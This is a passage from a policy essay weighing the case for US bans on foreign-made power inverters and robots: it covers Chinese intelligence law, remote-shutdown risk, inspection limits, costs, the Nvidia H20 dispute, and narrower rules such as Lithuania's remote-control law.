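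The procedure gives outsiders little chance to test the threat findings. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Holland & Knight, explains that the FCC usually updates the list on the next business day and does not reconsider whether the threat is real. A company that goes to court may also face the procedural objection that the FCC has raised against DJI.

### Who holds the access

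Almost every connected device meets the access premise, and the agencies have tried to limit the rules to devices that do. For example, the rules cover a robot only if it has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second.

The July definition of an inverter listed Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and "other similar connections". Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026), a law firm's analysis, pointed out that large solar plants often communicate by cable and so might escape the rule, although losing a large plant would do the most damage. On 20 August the FCC (2026) adopted a Pentagon revision that added wired connections. The revision also dropped inverters that cannot feed the public grid, because any trouble they caused would stay local. Both changes make the rule fit the argument better.

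However, whoever holds the signing key and runs the servers has access to the device, and that company may be in a different country from the factory.

Supporters of the restrictions also sometimes overstate what tests have shown. FDD's *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026) claims that Norwegian officials remotely disabled Chinese buses in November 2025. Ruter, which ran the test, reported only that the manufacturer could in theory disable them remotely.

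### What Chinese law requires

Most discussions of compulsion start with China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, cooperate with, and collaborate in national intelligence work" in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about that work secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Article 8, which gets less attention, requires the agencies to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

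According to an anonymous web page, Are We Screwed's *China intel law*, China's intelligence law applies to any device from a Chinese company, and there is no known way to refuse or appeal. This is the popular reading, but specialists disagree about how much the text supports it. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argued in 2017 that the law required citizens to help China's own spies, not just help catch foreign ones.

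In 2018 Huawei gave the FCC a declaration by two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, who argued that Chinese law does not let the government order a company to plant backdoors or spyware in its equipment. China's premier, Li Keqiang, said in March 2019 that the government would never ask companies to spy on other countries.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the Zhong Lun lawyers had mistaken the limits written in a statute for limits a company could enforce against the state. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center made a related point in the title of a 2019 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why it Doesn't Matter*. A government that faces few checks from its courts can pressure a company with or without a particular legal provision.

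The premise seems better understood as a claim that Chinese companies can't refuse their government in practice, which could be true even if Huawei's lawyers read the statute correctly. American agencies can compel companies too, but companies can contest the order in public. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. There is no public example of a Chinese manufacturer fighting an order this way, or of one being ordered to sabotage a customer's device.

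The secrecy clause makes denials less informative, because a company under orders would have to give the same denial as an innocent one.

The 2017 law also fits spying better than sabotage, since switching off another country's solar panels is not obviously "intelligence work". The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which lets the state requisition civilian resources in a war or similar emergency, is closer to what worries grid operators, though critics cite it less often.

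The 2021 rule on reporting vulnerabilities is more specific, and China has enforced it. It makes manufacturers report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry and forbids anyone to pass an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw that one of its engineers had found in Log4j, a free software component used around the world. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that organisations connected with China's Ministry of State Security could access the flaws that companies submitted.

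If the American agencies meant this rule when they described countries that keep flaws from customers, they were only partly right. The rule restricts publication before a fix exists, but it also requires manufacturers to promptly inform affected users who need to install one. Its main danger is that it may give Chinese intelligence a few weeks' head start on a flaw, which would help a hacker but would not provide a command channel. The rule also applies to foreign companies that supply such products in China, so buying from a Swedish or American firm doesn't avoid the rule entirely.

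### Whether Beijing would give the order

The best evidence that China wants the option of sabotage is Volt Typhoon, whose hackers spent years inside American utilities and took little. Mike Rogers, a former director of the NSA, told Reuters that China saw value in "placing at least some elements of our core infrastructure at risk". This evidence doesn't show that China would use its exporters to get that option.

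Using hidden capabilities would be expensive for China. Chinese companies account for two-thirds of the world's inverter exports, according to FDD, and dominate the market for humanoid robots, according to SecurityWeek. If one company shut down its customers' equipment on Beijing's orders, buyers in every country would have a reason to remove Chinese equipment, including equipment from companies that weren't involved.

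Supporters of the restrictions reply that if China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan, trade between them would probably have collapsed already, leaving China no American market to protect. This would weaken the commercial deterrent but not remove it, because China would still want to sell to Brazil, Saudi Arabia and perhaps much of Europe, and would need those customers more than before.

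The risk of retaliation, by contrast, grows with the damage. A blackout that killed people could lead to a military response, and the United States could attack Chinese infrastructure in the same way. China might accept that risk if it were already at war, but accepting it during a dispute over tariffs would be reckless.

These considerations make a limited operation more plausible than a spectacular one. A state could have a manufacturer degrade the inverters near one naval base, let everyone assume a fault, and keep most of its export trade if nobody found out. Hacking of the kind Volt Typhoon does is a cheaper way to do much the same, although a manufacturer's access is harder to remove than a hacker's.

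### The burden of proof

ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) quotes a critic named Strand, who says the current policies can feel like "market protectionism wrapped in the language of national security" and wants governments to validate software and hardware "regardless of who manufactures the technology".

The usual argument for restricting these devices is that a government can validate the software a robot has today, but the manufacturer can replace it tomorrow. This argument is troubling because it leaves a company no way to clear itself. DJI has asked for an inspection, and the argument gives the government a reason not to do one.

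The inspection premise is true only of devices whose makers can change them at will. If the owner controls the updates, an inspection stays valid for as long as the owner keeps the inspected version. The chips or code might still contain a function that a skilled engineer hid and the inspector missed, but this is a much smaller worry than the maker having an unlimited right to send new software. The inspection premise therefore depends heavily on the access premise, and any measure that restricts the maker's access weakens both.

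### How large the harm could be

The case for restricting inverters is strong on this point, because supply and demand on the grid must balance from second to second. Martin reports that, according to the agencies, companies headquartered in the United States made only 7 per cent of American inverter shipments in 2020. European and Israeli companies also sell inverters there, which makes the figure less alarming. The risk of a blackout depends on how many gigawatts one hostile government could reach at once, and the published findings leave that unclear for the United States.

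The argument is currently weaker for robots. FDD, which supports the ban, acknowledges that Chinese robot makers have a limited foothold in the American market. A few thousand robot dogs and humanoids can't do much harm to a country, and a vacuum cleaner that stops working does none.

Supporters of restrictions reply that governments should act before a market becomes dependent on a device. FDD argues that keeping robots out now is better than paying to remove them later, as American carriers have had to do with Huawei's equipment. This makes sense if robots will do a large share of the work in warehouses and hospitals. But the rule does not cover fixed industrial arms, and ClearanceJobs suggests that industrial robots should be the bigger worry because they could offer a way into a company's network.

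The premises would look stronger or weaker with evidence that somebody could, in principle, produce.

| Premise | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | A published test in which the manufacturer's own command stops a bus or an inverter | Independent tests showing that a device works normally and accepts no commands once its owner has closed the manufacturer's connection |
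| **Compulsion** | An authentic order to a manufacturer, or testimony from an employee who carried one out | A Chinese company that openly refused such an order and stayed in business |
| **Motive** | Leaked plans that rely on a manufacturer's access, or a failure during a dispute that investigators trace to one | A serious crisis in which Chinese-made equipment abroad kept working, though a state might simply be saving the option |
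| **Inspection** | A planted function that several competent teams had missed | A practical way for owners to check every update, for example by building it themselves from published source code |
| **Harm** | A grid study showing that the loss of one country's inverters would black out a region | A study showing that the grid could absorb the loss |

The harm premise is the easiest to settle, because grid operators can study it without a foreign government's help. Evidence on compulsion is the hardest to get, because the agencies that give such orders and the companies that receive them would both keep quiet.

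### The missing premise about cost

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A government also has to believe that the restriction will reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

On its blog, Project DisCo, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates the supply-chain cost of the FCC's restrictions on where products are made at about $4.4 billion over five years. The association's members would benefit from looser rules, so the figure may be high.

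The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cost about $6 billion by a common estimate. If the restrictions' only benefit were a lower chance of one blackout of that size, they would have to reduce that chance by about 73 percentage points over the five years to pay for themselves, which is not plausible. The reduction would need to be only 4.4 points for a $100 billion catastrophe, and less than half a point for a $1 trillion one.

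The calculation is crude because it leaves out the benefits of less spying and counts the cost of rules on drones and routers as well as inverters. But it shows why people who agree about the facts can disagree about the ban. The restrictions will seem wasteful to someone who pictures a day-long outage, but worth the cost to someone who pictures a wartime collapse of the grid.

The cost also limits which devices the argument can justify restricting. Goel and colleagues list wireless modules, medical devices, satellite navigation receivers and data-centre hardware as possible next targets. The first four premises apply to nearly all of them, so a government can decide where to stop only by weighing the size of the harm against the cost of avoiding it.

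### China's questions to Nvidia

Other governments can use the same argument against American products. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoor risks of its H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, and to submit documents. A commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, said that Nvidia would need "convincing security proofs" to regain trust.

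The regulator published no analysis of the chip and pointed instead to calls by American lawmakers for chips that could report their location. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May to require location checks on AI chips that need an export licence. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that they would be a gift to hackers. Reber was also responding to the lawmakers in Washington.

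The Chinese accusation doesn't reach even the first step of evidence, because nobody showed that Nvidia or anyone else could access an H20 from outside. As an argument about what might happen, though, it is about as good as the American argument about inverters. The United States can put legal pressure on Nvidia, members of Congress had openly discussed tracking and disabling chips, and Nvidia's customers can't inspect billions of transistors. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were not part of Nvidia's design, but they were unlikely to reassure a Chinese buyer.

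A defender of the American restrictions can accept all this. A government doesn't have to be impartial between itself and a rival, and any good reason China has to distrust American chips doesn't make Chinese inverters safer. But the comparison counts against anyone who treats China's demand as absurd and the American one as obviously justified. It also shows that a country can use the argument to protect its own industry. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20 while promoting domestic chips.

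### Where the US rules depart from the argument

The argument concerns governments that could compel a manufacturer to attack the United States. But the rules apply to production in every foreign country, and the FCC described the robot ban as "country neutral", according to Deseret News' *FCC bans household robots* (2026). The Republican Study Committee's *Trump Administration Delivers on RSC’s Call to Ban Chinese Power Inverters* (2026), however, presents the inverter rule as a ban on Chinese products.

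There may be a practical reason for a neutral rule. Chinese companies can move assembly to Vietnam or Mexico, and a rule without exceptions saves officials from chasing them. It also avoids naming China, whose leader was due to meet Donald Trump in September. But neither point supports the compulsion premise for Germany or Japan. Project DisCo argues that equipment from a close ally does not raise the same concerns, and that treating it the same way could push trusted partners out of American supply chains.

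The test for "foreign-produced" fits the argument even less well. A robot is exempt from the ban if it is assembled in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that foreign design and development no longer disqualify a product, although they did under the router rule. The agencies listed insecure updates among the dangers, but the test does not consider who sends them. A robot assembled in Texas could therefore run software written in Shenzhen, receive updates from a server there, and still fall outside the ban.

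As with drones and routers, the listing exempts models already approved and devices people already own. This leaves most of the supposed danger in place, although immediately banning two-thirds of the world's inverter exports would also have been disruptive. FDD calls the exemption critical for inverters but wants the FCC to revoke older approvals eventually. Owners need software updates, but the waiver that allows them keeps open the channel that worries the agencies.

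Energy-Storage.news' *Trump cites 'unusual and extraordinary threat' in executive order* reports that in August Trump issued an emergency ban on imported inverters, transformers and batteries that pose a potential risk to the grid. The ban is to cover deals begun after 26 August 2026, according to PV Tech's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (2026). Because the order applies to deals, it could cover inverters that the FCC's rule still allows to be sold.

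Federal agencies can still buy and use the listed robots and inverters, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026). It is odd to keep a robot out of homes because it is dangerous but allow it in government offices, though separate purchasing laws may fill some of that gap. The House version of the annual defence bill, for instance, targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

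Stoel Rives reviewed the exemption application for inverters and found that it includes no code audit, no outside check of the firmware and no way for a company to show that nobody can manipulate its device remotely. Applicants must instead give a detailed plan for manufacturing in the United States, including spending, hiring and the floor area of new factories. The Decoder reports that The Verge criticised the application for robots on the same grounds.

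The criticism goes slightly too far. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), robot makers must also disclose their owners, the nationality of their directors, any influence by a foreign government, and which companies are responsible for software updates. These disclosures are directly relevant to who can access the devices and whether a government could compel the maker to misuse them. The agencies could also defend the lack of a technical test on their own premise that testing cannot establish that a device is safe, but a promise to build a factory in the United States cannot establish that either.

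The FCC granted its first exemptions on 9 September, to four robot lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that in October the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already approved robot for the first time. By 2 December it had exempted further robots and some inverters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots. Exempting a Swedish lawnmower is consistent with the argument about hostile governments, but it also suggests that the rule should not have covered the lawnmower.

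### Industrial policy as a motive

Most of these mismatches disappear if one purpose of the rules is to bring factories to the United States, and the agencies said that it is. Both findings list a supply-chain weakness before cybersecurity, and the robot finding warns against leaving the economy to "the whims of foreign entities", in a passage that The Decoder quotes. Goel and colleagues describe the FCC as the "tip of the spear" for a security-driven industrial policy.

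Dependence on a rival's factories is a security problem, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for hidden functions. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earth metals, and some carmakers outside China had to stop production lines for lack of magnets. China imposed the restrictions openly, through export licences, and did not need hidden functions in any device.

Martin remarks that the agencies justified the import ban, "without irony", by the need to prevent a disruption in the supply of inverters. But the ban is a strange remedy in the short run, because it leaves buyers with fewer new models to choose from. It might still make sense over ten years if American production grows.

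The two motives also need different rules. A government that fears sabotage should care most about who controls the software and might accept a motor or a metal frame from anywhere, while one that fears losing supplies should care about motors, magnets and batteries, whoever writes the code. Because the rules use one test of origin for both, they restrict harmless allied products and miss some foreign-controlled software. They also make it hard for the public to tell how worried the agencies are about a hidden shutdown, since the industrial motive would be enough to explain the ban.

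### Narrower rules

The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, completed in January 2025, follows the argument much more closely. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives automated cars, if the supplier has a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the connectivity hardware ban with model year 2030, which gives manufacturers time to find other suppliers.

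The car rule, unlike the robot rule, makes an exception for Chinese software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese control maintains or changes it after that date. The Commerce Department was willing to accept old Chinese code, which engineers have time to inspect, once the supplier could no longer alter it.

Sidley notes that the vehicle rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which the department intends to deal with separately. The robot rule excludes connected vehicles of any weight, so neither rule covers a full-sized city bus. Ruter's test of such a bus provides some of the best public evidence of a possible remote shutdown. American transit agencies mostly avoid Chinese buses because a law passed in 2019 restricts the use of federal money to buy them.

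The European Union has taken a similar approach to inverters. In 2026 it limited EU funding for projects that use inverters from suppliers it regards as high-risk, most of them Chinese. Governments can justify a limit on their own spending more easily than a ban, and private buyers remain free to choose. But the limit doesn't affect the Chinese inverters already on European roofs, and households that pay for their own solar panels can still buy the cheapest inverters, whoever makes them. If the danger comes from the total capacity that one country's manufacturers can switch off, a funding rule only slows the growth of that capacity.

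In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that bars companies from China and other countries it considers a threat from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners may keep their Chinese inverters if somebody else manages them. The law took effect for new installations in May 2025, and existing ones had another year to comply.

Of these designs, Lithuania's best fits the argument's premises. It leaves harmless hardware alone, covers equipment already in use and does not require proof of what Beijing intends. But it is hard to enforce, because an inspector has to check that the connection is really closed, and an undocumented radio of the kind Reuters' sources described would get around the law. The law also does not cover small rooftop systems, which fall below its size limit, although a million of them have the combined capacity of several large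 power stations.

An electricity company can afford engineers to install and test safeguards such as local control and network barriers, but a household almost certainly can't. For household products, a government could instead put the duty on the manufacturer, for example by refusing to approve any inverter that stops working when its owner disconnects it from the internet. This rule would apply equally to Chinese, American and German companies, and a laboratory could check compliance in an afternoon by disconnecting an inverter. It would not stop a harmful command from reaching the many inverters that stayed online, so grid operators would still need to limit how much capacity any one company could control.
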